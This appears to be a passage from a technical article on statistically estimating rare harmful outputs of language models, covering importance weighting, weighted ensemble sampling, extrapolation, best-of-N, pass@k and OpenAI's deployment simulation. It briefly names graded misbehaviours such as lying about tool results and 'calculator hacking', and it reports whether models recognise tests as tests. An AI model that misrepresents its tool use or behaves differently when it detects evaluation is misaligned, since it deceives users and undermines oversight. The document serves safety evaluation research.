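Suppose newly included answers make up half of the new rate, and the proposal produces such an answer with probability η = 1/100,000. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is at least five times the new rate. The ideal proposal for the old definition produces only answers which that definition counts, so η is zero and no weighting can recover the newly included answers' share of the rate.

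Liu and colleagues tested this with TinyStories-33M, another small model trained on children's stories, by having it continue a story about a rhinoceros. A classifier scored each continuation for toxicity. The original event was a score of at least 5, and the wider definitions lowered that threshold to 4.5, 4 and 3. They reused samples from two proposal methods: the method of Angell and colleagues, and one from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which guides generation with learned predictions of whether a partial text will end in the event. They compared both with several versions of their own method, weighted ensemble sampling. All rates below are per 100,000 continuations.

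| Toxicity threshold | Direct sampling | Angell and colleagues' method | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted ensemble (three versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 3.8 to 4.3 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.4 to 6.8 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 11.9 to 12.4 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 28.5 to 29.5 |

At the lowest threshold, the two proposal methods gave estimates that were 58% and 61% too low. They captured only about 30% of the probability that the wider definition added. The three versions of weighted ensemble sampling in the table gave estimates within about 2% of the correct value, and a fourth, simpler version gave one that was 14% too high.

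The direct estimates came from about a million continuations, of which only 46 counted as toxic at the original threshold. The reference rate is therefore uncertain by about 15%, so differences of a few percent in the first row could be sampling error. At the lowest threshold, about 300 counted as toxic, which reduces the uncertainty to about 6%, so sampling error can't explain shortfalls of 60%. However, these figures come from one story opening and one small model. Lowering a threshold also adds only milder cases of the same behaviour. A definition that adds a different kind of harm could leave even less to reuse in a proposal's samples.

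An evaluator who expects the definition of harm to change can build the cache as a defensive mixture, combining outputs from the proposal with some ordinary outputs from the original model. This helps most when the newly included behaviour is mild and fairly common, because the original model's outputs are then likely to contain some examples. The evaluator should also keep the proposal's harmless outputs, since some of them may count as harmful under a wider definition.

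### Weighted ensemble sampling

Physics researchers introduced weighted ensemble sampling in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. The method generates all its text with the original model but devotes more of the budget to partial answers that look likely to become harmful. The version by Liu and colleagues works as follows.

1. Start N empty answers and give each a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every answer by a few tokens, leaving the weights alone.
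3. Sort the partial answers into groups according to some sign of how likely they are to end in harm.
4. Give each group about the same number of places, and fill them by drawing from the group's members at random, in proportion to their weights. In a small group, some members get copied, which is called splitting. In a crowded one, some disappear, which is called merging.
5. Divide each group's total weight equally among its places.
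6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the answers are nearly complete, let the model finish them, and add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose there are 100 partial answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and after ten tokens 95 look like refusals and five look like the start of compliance. Each group gets 50 places, so the refusals now have a weight of 0.95 / 50 = 0.019 each and the promising answers 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. If ten of the promising answers end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 10 × 0.001 = 1%. Without splitting, the five promising answers would have produced about one harmful answer, too few to show much about how often such openings lead to harm. However, splitting can't remove the noise in the earlier step. If eight of the 100 had looked promising instead of five, the estimate would have been about 1.6%.

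The estimate is unbiased because splitting and merging leave each partial answer's weight unchanged on average. A partial answer with weight w, in a group with total weight W and m places, gets m · w/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/m, so their expected total weight is w. This is true for any grouping, so a poor grouping increases the variance without adding bias. The method also needs no probability ratios or rescoring.

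The weights don't depend on what counts as harmful, so the finished answers still represent everything the original model produces. If the definition changes, the evaluator judges the answers again and adds up the weights of those that now count as harmful. Some precision may be lost, though much less than if refusals had been dropped altogether. In the example, merging reduced 95 refusals to 50, so a newly defined harm that occurs among them would have about half as many examples.

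How many samples the method saves depends on how it groups partial texts. Toxicity scores are not very informative for the first few words of a story, so Liu and colleagues first grouped partial texts by the model's internal activations and switched to grouping by score later in the story. In a test with another story opening and a rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping of this kind made each sample worth about two direct samples. Grouping by score alone made each sample worth 0.38 direct samples, and random grouping made it worth 0.18, so a poor grouping is worse than sampling directly.

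In the same test, the best versions' average estimates were within about 4% of the reference rate, compared with 35% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But the reference rate comes from 13 toxic continuations, so it is uncertain by more than 25% and can't be used to rank methods on differences of this size.

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using five runs of 1,024 samples each. For requests about disinformation, hate and illegal goods, the weighted ensemble's average estimates differed from the direct rates by 14% to 26%, while those from Angell and colleagues' method differed by 31% to 129%. For two of the three topics, however, the proposal meant to be less safe gave harmful answers less often than the original model did (1.9% of the time compared with 3.8% for hate). Such a proposal loses the main advantage of the approach, so the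 results provide little evidence of how a well-tuned one would compare.

Ordinary sampling would have been about as precise here. At the disinformation rate of 2.6%, an estimate from 1,024 direct samples has a standard error of 0.50 percentage points, and the weighted ensemble's estimates varied by 0.52 percentage points between runs.

Weighted ensemble sampling can't improve an existing cache, because the splitting has to happen while the model is generating. The outputs it produces also share openings, so the usual standard error, which assumes independent outputs, is too small. The simplest remedy is to repeat the whole run several times and calculate the error from how much the estimates vary.

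### Extrapolating from conditions where failures are common

Weighting and splitting both require the harmful behaviour to appear in the samples. Extrapolation is meant to work even when it doesn't, by measuring something more common and assuming that a pattern in it continues.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) is an early comparison of the two approaches. The inputs were random and the model always picked its most probable next token, which is the reverse of the problem above. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make the model pick a particular token, where the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The models had one, two or four layers, small enough to find the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

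Wu and Hilton's weighting methods searched for inputs that favoured the token, then weighted them to correct for sampling them more often than usual. The main extrapolation method used only random inputs. It split the activations for each input into two parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. Weighting was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than direct sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because weighting is likely to fail when the search can't find an input that triggers the behaviour.

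*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* later applied splitting to the same kind of problem. Splitting raises a threshold in stages and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next, so a one-in-a-million event can be estimated as six steps, each with a probability of one in ten.

Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from a less safe model to the original. They blended the token scores of Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that no longer refuses, varying the original's share of the blend, α. They measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that rate wherever it was below 50%, and extended the line to α = 1, the original model. This method avoids the instability that long answers cause in importance weights, because it doesn't use them.

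They report needing up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but for separating two groups of requests rather than estimating rates. Among requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts, they tested how well each method could separate those with at least one compliance in 100,000 attempts from those with none. A method can rank requests well and still be wrong about every rate by a factor of ten. Their extrapolation also beat importance weighting, but their importance weighting sampled the non-refusing model directly, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

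The main risk is that the line bends beyond the measured points. Suppose the compliance rate is 10% at α = 0.5, 3% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.7. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the rate predicts about 3 in 10,000 for the original model. If the logarithm falls only half as fast after 0.7, the true rate is about 18 in 10,000, nearly six times higher. More samples at the same three points would make the fit more precise but wouldn't reveal the bend. Pernice and Aranguri found the relationship roughly straight for their model and say it may not hold elsewhere. They fitted the line using at most 100 answers per point, so the lowest nonzero rate they could measure at any point was 1%, a thousand times higher than a predicted rate of 1 in 100,000.

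An evaluator can check the extrapolated line with the same samples. Token scores give the probability of each answer under both its blend and the original model, so the evaluator can also reweight the blends' answers to estimate the original model's behaviour. The weights should be most even for blends close to the original. If the weighted and extrapolated estimates differ widely, the evaluator has reason to distrust at least one of them and to draw a larger share of the samples from blends closer to the original.

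## Repeated tries, best-of-N selection and a new mix of prompts

An evaluator doesn't need text probabilities when a change doesn't affect how the model answers each prompt. For example, users may try a request many times instead of once, the developer may add a step that picks the best of several answers, or the traffic may shift towards other topics. The probability of each text then cancels out of the weight, leaving a count, a rank or a ratio of prompt frequencies. Long answers are therefore no harder to reuse than short ones.

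### Repeated tries

Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep regenerating until one appears. If each answer to a prompt is harmful with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the cache holds n answers to the prompt and c of them are harmful, the obvious estimate replaces the harm rate p with c/n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows that this estimate is biased. The chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries rises more slowly as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With a true harm rate of 5% and n = k = 10, the true chance is 40%, but the obvious estimate averages 28%.

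Chen and colleagues wanted to know how often at least one of k generated programs would pass its tests, a measure they call pass@k. Their unbiased estimator works equally well with harmful answers in place of correct programs:

1. Any k cached answers, picked without looking at the verdicts, are a fair sample of k independent tries.
2. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k answers from n. In C(n − c, k) of them, none of the answers is harmful.
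3. The share of picks with at least one harmful answer is therefore 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The estimate from each pick is right on average, so the average over all picks is too. With n = 1,000, c = 2 and k = 100, a pick avoids both harmful answers with probability (900/1,000) × (899/999) = 0.81, so the estimate is 0.19. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two harmful answers. A 95% interval for p runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, which puts the 100-try rate between 2% and 52%.

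The tries must also be independent draws for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. An attacker who rewords the request after each refusal uses a new prompt each time, and the answers cached for the old wording may not reliably predict the answers to the new one. For a set of prompts, the evaluator should calculate the estimate for each prompt and then average the estimates, because pooling all the answers first would treat every prompt as equally risky.

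### More tries than the cache holds

The formula works only up to k = n. For larger k, every estimate calculated from c is biased for some prompts. For a single prompt, the average of any such estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while (1 − p)^k is a polynomial of degree k. When k is larger than n, the two can't be equal for every value of p.

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that adding prompts does not, in general, make up for short runs if the evaluator has only the pooled counts from n answers per prompt. For every k above n, two populations of prompts can produce exactly the same counts and still have different k-try rates. Here is such a pair for n = 2.

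| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rates of the prompts | Half at 0%, half at 20% | 80% at 5%, 20% at 30% |
| Neither of two answers harmful | 82% | 82% |
| One of two harmful | 16% | 16% |
| Both harmful | 2% | 2% |
| At least one harmful in 100 tries | 50% | 99.5% |

A million prompts with two answers each would not tell A from B. A third answer to each prompt would begin to.

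Singh and Singh used public data in which Llama-3 models had attempted each mathematics or programming problem 10,000 times. They asked how precisely 16 answers per problem could determine the results of 1,000 tries, even with an unlimited number of problems. For Llama-3-70B on competitive programming, the 16-answer counts were compatible with the model solving anywhere from 22% to 50% of the problems within 1,000 tries, while the full data gave 29%. On competition mathematics, the share of problems that the same model would fail to solve in 1,000 tries could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. In a safety test, this unsolved share corresponds to the share of harmful requests that the model withstands on every try.

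With 64 answers per problem, the range for programming narrowed almost to a single value, and the range for mathematics narrowed to within about 4%. Those calculations leave out the sampling error of a real evaluation with a hundred or so problems. Sixty-four answers may not be enough elsewhere, because the width of the range depends on the whole distribution of rates. When Singh and Singh changed only the easy problems in a constructed test, the width still varied by several orders of magnitude.

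Cruder bounds are easy to calculate from the share s of prompts that give no harmful answer in n tries. The share that gives none in a larger number of tries, k, lies between s^(k/n) and s. For example, if 99% of prompts give no harmful answer in 100 tries, between 37% and 99% will give none in 10,000. The low figure applies if all prompts are equally risky, and the high one if 1% always give a harmful answer and the rest never do.

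A narrower answer requires an assumption about how harm rates vary between prompts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that on any single problem, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries, k. Averaged over many problems, that chance can fall much more slowly, as a power of k, because the problems with the lowest success rates come to dominate the average. Llama 3 8B didn't follow this power law under repeated jailbreak attempts, because its success rates lacked the necessary tail of very small values.

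*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to predict results for up to 1,000 tries from between one and 100 answers per problem. It fits a beta distribution, a two-parameter curve, to the problems' success rates and spends extra samples on the hard problems. Singh and Singh fitted the same kind of curve to counts from 64 tries at school mathematics problems. It predicted that 0.001% of the problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 tries, but the estimate from the full data was about 0.2%. Nearly all of the difference came from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000. A beta curve may still forecast well, and an evaluator can test it by holding back some longer runs. A forecast for k above n should state the assumption behind it and, if possible, the range of results that could occur without that assumption.

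### Picking the best of N answers

Many systems generate N answers to a prompt, score each with a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) and show the user only the highest-scoring one. An evaluator who has judged ordinary answers may want to know how often these selected answers are harmful.

Let r be an answer's rank, meaning the probability that a fresh answer to the same prompt would score lower. The answer wins if the model generates it in one of the N positions and the other N − 1 answers all score lower. The probability of this is about N · p(y | x) · r^(N−1). Dividing by p(y | x), the probability of the answer under ordinary sampling, gives the weight:

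w ≈ N · r^(N−1).

The text probability cancels out, and the evaluator can estimate r by generating more answers to the prompt and counting how many score lower. The formula is approximate only because the same answer can come up twice. If r₊ is the probability that a new answer scores no higher than the answer in question, the exact weight is (r₊^N − r^N) / (r₊ − r), provided different answers have different scores.

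Schweisthal and colleagues build their method on this weight and prove that it never exceeds N. Strict overlap also holds automatically, because ordinary sampling can produce any answer that selection can return, but practical overlap still shrinks as N grows.

| N | Weight at rank 0.5 | At rank 0.9 | At rank 0.99 | At the top | Effective sample size as a share of the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
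| 4 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4 | 44% |
| 16 | 0.0005 | 3.3 | 13.8 | 16 | 12% |
| 256 | 0 | 0 | 19.7 | 256 | 0.8% |

Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1). The effective sample size is therefore a share (2N − 1)/N² of the cache, or about 2/N, which gives the last column. Schweisthal and colleagues found a similar decline on 3,973 school mathematics problems with one judged answer each. Their effective sample size fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256, compared with the 31 expected from 2/N. They estimated each rank from only 511 other answers, which makes the weights more uneven and accounts for most of the gap.

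The best-of-N harm rate depends on how the scorer ranks harmful answers. Suppose 1% of answers to a prompt are harmful and N is 16. With a scorer that always ranks harmful answers last, the user practically never sees one. If the scorer always ranks them first, the user sees one whenever any of the 16 is harmful, which happens 15% of the time. The k-try rate with k = N is therefore an upper bound on the best-of-N harm rate for any scorer, and an evaluator can calculate it without the scorer.

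Weights are for caches with one or a few verdicts per prompt. When every prompt has many judged answers, the evaluator can instead average the winning answer's verdict over all ways of picking N of those answers, as with repeated tries.

### Schweisthal and colleagues' estimator and its rule for choosing N

Their estimator is doubly robust. For each prompt, the evaluator generates a pool of further answers and scores them. The estimate starts with the outcome model's average prediction for the winner over all ways of picking N answers from the pool. It then adds a correction based on the one answer that has a verdict, using a rank weight estimated from the same pool. The estimated weight is right on average for any pool of at least N − 1 answers, so a poor outcome model doesn't bias the result.

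Schweisthal and colleagues tested this on three small language models and two reward models, measuring correct answers rather than harm. They had 512 answers to each problem and knew which were correct, but showed the estimators whether just one answer per problem was correct. They repeated this 500 times. The results for the six combinations at N = 256 were as follows.

| Estimator | Typical error (points) | How often the 95% interval held the true value |
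|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 1.3 to 9.7 | Never |
| Rank weights alone | 16 to 20 | 92% to 95% |
| Doubly robust | 4 to 10 | 75% to 90% |

The correction removed the bias, but at this N it added so much noise that the uncorrected outcome model came closer to the true value in all six cases. The evaluator couldn't have known from the cache which estimate was closer. The doubly robust intervals were also too narrow at this N, although their coverage was close to 95% for most smaller values.

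The method needs no new verdicts, but at N = 256 it still requires generating at least 255 new answers per prompt. Once those answers exist, the evaluator could also pick the actual winners and have some of them judged. A hundred newly judged winners give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so at N = 256 they are about as informative as the 3,973 old verdicts. At N = 8, the rank weights have an effective sample size of about 930, so the old verdicts are well worth using.

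Choosing N requires verdicts on whether the answers are correct, because a higher reward-model score doesn't guarantee a better answer. When OASST-RM-2.1, one of the reward models, selected among Qwen3.5-4B's answers, the winners' scores kept rising with N but accuracy fell, ending 1.5 points lower at N = 256 than with no selection. An evaluator who picks the N with the highest estimated accuracy will often pick one whose estimate is high by luck.

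Schweisthal and colleagues' "Safe Improvement" rule guards against this. It estimates the gain over N = 1 for each candidate N and calculates lower confidence limits that hold for all the candidates at once. It then chooses the N with the highest limit, or stays at N = 1 if no limit is above zero. For Qwen3.5-4B with that reward model, picking the best doubly robust estimate led to a worse system than N = 1 in 73% of repetitions. The rule reduced this to 14%, still above the 5% guaranteed for large samples. Because the rule is cautious, it gains less when selection does help. With the better reward model and Gemma-2-2B, it gained 20.6 points out of a possible 23.7.

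An evaluator would apply the rule to safety by replacing accuracy with the rate of harmless answers. If the cache contains no harmful answers and the outcome model predicts none, every candidate N looks equally safe.

### A new mix of prompts

When only the mix of prompts changes, the evaluator weights each cached output by its prompt's new frequency divided by its old frequency. Exact prompts seldom recur, so the evaluator usually sorts them into categories and weights each output by its category's new share of prompts divided by its old share. This gives the same result as averaging the harm rates of the categories, weighted by their new shares.

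Suppose ordinary requests have a harm rate of 0.1% and chemistry requests 5%. If chemistry rises from 5% of the traffic to 20%, the total changes as follows:

- old mix: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.35%
- new mix: 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%

The harm rate triples although the model hasn't changed. Ordinary outputs get a weight of 0.84 and chemistry outputs a weight of 4. If the cache holds 10,000 outputs from different prompts, only 500 are about chemistry, and they cause almost all of the uncertainty. The standard error is 0.20 points, about the same as from 2,800 fresh outputs from the new mix. Since the model is still available, the evaluator can improve the estimate with the least work by generating and judging more chemistry answers and reusing the rest of the cache as it is.

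A category that is absent from the cache has no measured harm rate to reweight. Suppose 5% of the new traffic concerns drug doses, which nobody asked about before, and the other 95% is split between ordinary and chemistry requests as above. The covered part contributes 1.03 percentage points. If the evaluator drops the new category and rescales the other shares to add up to 100%, the estimate is 1.08%, which assumes that dosing questions are as risky as the average of the rest. Without that assumption, the overall harm rate could be anywhere between 1.03% and 6.03%. A small fresh sample can narrow this range considerably. If 300 new answers to dosing questions contain no harm, the category's rate is probably below 1%, in which case it adds at most about 0.05 percentage points to the total.

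A change inside a category is harder to notice. The 5% rate for chemistry might be an average over two kinds of question, with homework questions making up 90% of the category at a rate of 1% and pointed questions about toxic compounds making up 10% at a rate of 41%. If the pointed share rises to 30% among the new users, the rate for chemistry becomes 13% and the total 2.7%. The reweighted estimate stays at 1.08%, because the category shares are still 80% and 20%. This error is likely, since whatever brings in more chemistry questions may well bring in a different kind of user. Finer categories reduce the problem but leave fewer outputs in each.

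### Weighting prompts by similarity

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents BIS, a method that predicts a model's average score on a new benchmark from its scores on an old one, without hand-made categories. BERT, a small language model, turns each prompt into a point described by 768 numbers. Two further models, one fitted to the old prompts and one to the new, estimate how densely each set of prompts clusters around any given point. The weight of an old prompt is its density among the new prompts divided by its density among the old ones. BIS caps the largest tenth of the weights, rescales all the weights to sum to 1 and uses them to average the old scores.

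Shi and colleagues tested BIS on two collections of about a thousand programming tasks each, using each collection to predict how four CodeLlama models would score on the other. The average error was 1.1 points for a score that measures how closely the code resembles a reference solution. They measured the share of programs that pass their tests only for the smallest model, and the estimate was 2.2 points too low in one direction and 2.1 points too high in the other.

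These errors look small partly because the two collections were about equally hard. Shi and colleagues used a linear regression for comparison, and its errors in the two directions were equal in size and opposite in sign, as they would be if it simply returned the old average. If it did, the collections' average similarity scores differed by at most 3.4 points, and predicting no change would have been off by about 1.7. The errors for passing tests were also nearly equal and opposite, which suggests that the weights barely changed that estimate either.

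The results also depended heavily on the density model. Replacing it with a mixture of bell curves raised the average error to about 30 points. Shi and colleagues could see which model worked because they already had the new scores, which someone using BIS in practice wouldn't have. With only 100 prompts in each collection, errors reached 17 points. The researchers didn't test BIS across programming languages or very different kinds of task, and they acknowledge that a few weights could dominate the result if the prompts overlap little.

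BIS also keeps the model fixed. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* examines methods that predict a new model's score from a few of its answers and other models' results. These methods become less accurate when the new model is stronger than the ones they learned from, and few of them then beat a plain average of the scores on the new model's answers.

An average error of 1.1 percentage points is larger than the harm rate in many settings, including the 0.35% in the chemistry example. BIS also needs the new prompts to fit their density, and an evaluator who has those prompts can run the model on a few hundred of them chosen at random. At a harm rate of 1%, 300 judged answers give a standard error of 0.6 points, which doesn't depend on how well anyone modelled the prompts.

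## Conversations and agent runs

Estimates for conversations and agent tasks also require text probabilities, one for each of the model's outputs. A run is one whole conversation or task: the opening prompt, the model's first output, the response from the user or a tool, the next output, and so on. A run counts as harmful if any of the model's outputs meets the definition of harm.

### The weight of a run

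Write x₁ for the opening prompt, yₜ for the model's output at turn t, xₜ₊₁ for what the user or tool sends back, and sₜ for everything in the run up to and including xₜ. The logged probability of a run is then

D(x₁) · Π q(yₜ | sₜ) · Π g(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ, yₜ),

where g is the probability of the user's or tool's response. Under the target condition, p takes the place of q. If D and g are unchanged they cancel, and the weight of a run with T model turns is

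W = Π p(yₜ | sₜ) / q(yₜ | sₜ), for t = 1 to T.

Each factor is the weight of one reply, which the evaluator gets by rescoring that reply with the full history before it. Leaving out the history would give the wrong probabilities. When *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) removed the earlier turns but kept the last user message the same, 44.7% of the answers changed materially.

g cancels only if users and tools respond to the same history as they did before. Their overall behaviour can still change. For example, users will argue more often with a model that refuses more, and the weights account for this by counting logged runs with refusals more heavily. The evaluator doesn't need to know what users privately want, as long as the same kinds of people use both systems and neither model receives any input that is missing from the log.

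The condition fails if a company announces a new model and people start testing its limits, or if a search tool returns different pages in September than it did in March. The weight then needs an extra factor for the change in g. That factor is usually unknown, because nobody can compute how likely a person was to send a given message. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of weighting methods across the sciences, lists as an open problem what an evaluator can still learn when the user's behaviour is unknown.

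### How quickly long runs lose their value

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step, such as searching the web and running code. The logged agent chose each half the time, and the target agent would search 70% of the time and run code 30%. A search has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 and a code step has a ratio of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Under the logged condition, the average squared ratio is

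0.5 × 1.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 1.16.

If the steps are independent, the average squared weight of a run of T steps is 1.16^T, so n runs have an effective sample size of about n / 1.16^T.

| Steps per run | Average squared weight | What 1,000 logged runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 862 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 476 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 227 |
| 20 | 19.5 | 51 |
| 50 | 1,671 | 0.6 |

After 50 steps, a thousand logged runs provide less information than one run of the new agent. The effective sample size computed from an actual cache can't fall below 1 and would typically be around 10 here, which is too optimistic because the cache is missing many of the runs that should have the largest weights. More than half of the new agent's runs contain at least 35 searches, but only about three in 1,000 logged runs do.

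A smaller change is easier to handle. If the target searched 55% of the time, 1,000 runs of 50 steps would have an effective sample size of about 608. But a real agent writes a text at every step instead of choosing between two buttons, so text length adds to the effect of the number of steps. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* notes that whole-run weights become unreliable over long responses and many turns, which is why researchers often compute weights for single turns or partial runs.

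### Why replaying a conversation is not an estimate

Feeding the logged user messages to the new model one at a time and judging its replies avoids the need for weights, but every message after the first was written in response to the original model's replies.

Suppose a logged user asked how to get into a partner's phone, the old model gave five steps, and the user then asked how step 4 works on a newer phone. In a replay, the new model refuses the first request and then has no step 4 to explain, so it looks safe on both turns. But a user who had been refused might have claimed that the phone was their own. If half of the refused users would argue like this, and the new model would comply with a fifth of them, its true harm rate is 10%. The replay finds 0% because the old model answered the logged users, so they had no reason to argue.

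A larger log doesn't remove this error. Correcting it requires knowing how likely each user would have been to write the same message after the new model's reply. That probability is the factor g, which nobody can compute.

*TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, gave one model the user turns from another model's conversations. This raised or lowered scores substantially, depending on which model had produced the conversations. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a replay gives a conservative estimate, or even one with a known bias. Models also scored 7.0 points higher when fixed templates supplied the user's information than when a simulated user did, partly because the simulated user sometimes left things out.

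The same problem arises with harmful behaviour. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) measures social bias with a simulated user who reacts to the model's replies. In one category, Llama-3.1-8B gave more biased replies on an older benchmark with prewritten user turns, but those conversations scored poorly for coherence. Comparisons between models also depended on whether the user's turns were fixed or reactive.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

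*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's deployment simulation. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic, keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. The candidate model then writes one reply, and a GPT-5 grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced in June that the company had started using the method.

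If the new model writes only the next reply to the opening of a stored conversation, every user message in that opening still answers the reply before it. This avoids the mismatch between user messages and replies that spoils a replay. However, the old model wrote the earlier replies. The method therefore estimates how the new model would behave if it took over the old model's conversations for one turn, and it can miss behaviour that depends on where the new model would have led the conversation.

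The simulation predicted large changes well. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between two releases, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

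That correlation was easier to achieve because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A tougher test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the researchers' main registered hypothesis failed. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, although a developer doesn't know beforehand which those will be. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the real rates, but they had improved the method after the model's release.

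| GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was about 21 times too low, and it predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate tripled.

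To find the source of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. This removed the mismatch in the earlier replies, so any remaining error came from differences between the test setup and the live product. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Switching between GPT-5.2's openings and GPT-5.4's changed the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the test and the live product gave different results mainly because they used different sampling systems, and say they have since fixed this.

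The factor of 2.5 is encouraging for releases this similar. It reflects the effects of both the old model's replies and any change in what users asked between the two periods. The researchers warn against expecting the same result when a model gains new abilities or tools, because the old openings may contain nothing that would lead the model to use them.

The simulation also measures a rate per reply, not the share of conversations that go wrong. In *DyMT-ESB*, cumulative bias was still growing between the fifth and tenth turns. In preliminary experiments, the researchers at OpenAI found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates, but those estimates were also of rates per reply. The simulation can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 10 million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

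The model is less likely to recognise a simulated conversation as a test than a conventional evaluation. A GPT-5.2 classifier labelled at least 98.9% of runs from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similarly low share of simulated ones. People outside the company can use openings from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic.

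### When the next step calls a tool

Regenerating a reply is harder for an agent because one reply can involve many tool calls. The evaluator can rarely restore every file and service to its earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers used another language model to simulate the tools, working from about 120,000 coding runs by the company's employees. They gave this simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

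A second model then compared the real ending of a run with the simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. The overlap problem arises here too. The original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path, because the run contains only the responses to the old agent's commands and the simulator has to generate the others.

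*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* uses a simulator because importance weights often can't be computed from agent logs. The logs often mix runs from several models, versions and prompting methods, so nobody knows how likely each logged action was. The simulator generates the environment's responses one at a time, because the agent has to see each response before choosing its next action. It is trained on the logged runs, so an evaluator has little reason to trust it on actions that the logs don't contain.

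### Fewer steps and coarser choices

An evaluator who does have the probabilities can reduce the damage from long runs by weighting step by step. As in the keyword test, multiplication can stop without bias once the verdict is settled, which here means at the run's first harmful output. The estimate is then

Ĥ = (1/n) Σ Wᵢ, summed over the harmful runs,

where Wᵢ includes only the ratios up to that output in run i. In the two-action example, if harm always happens by the fifth step, 1,000 runs of 50 steps are worth about 476 instead of less than one. If the harm comes at the end of a long task, stopping early saves nothing.

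A more drastic remedy is to estimate only the next decision. The evaluator uses a single turn's ratio and ignores those of earlier turns, so 1,000 logged turns in the example count as 862 however long the runs are. But like OpenAI's simulation, this changes the question. It estimates what would happen if the new model made one decision in situations the old model had created.

The evaluator can also weight a coarse choice, such as which tool the model uses, instead of the exact text. Write a for the choice. The probability of an output splits into two parts:

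p(y | s) = p(a | s) · p(y | a, s).

If the change affects only how often the model makes each choice, the second part cancels and the ratio is p(a | s) / q(a | s). This suits a system where a separate rule decides when to search the web and the model that writes the answers stays the same. The coarse ratio is the average of the full ratios over all outputs with that choice, so it varies less than they do.

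Coarse weights mislead when the model also changes how it carries out a choice. Suppose the old agent used the command line in 30% of its steps and only listed files, while the new agent uses it equally often but sometimes deletes files. The coarse weight is 1 everywhere, so the estimated harm rate does not change.

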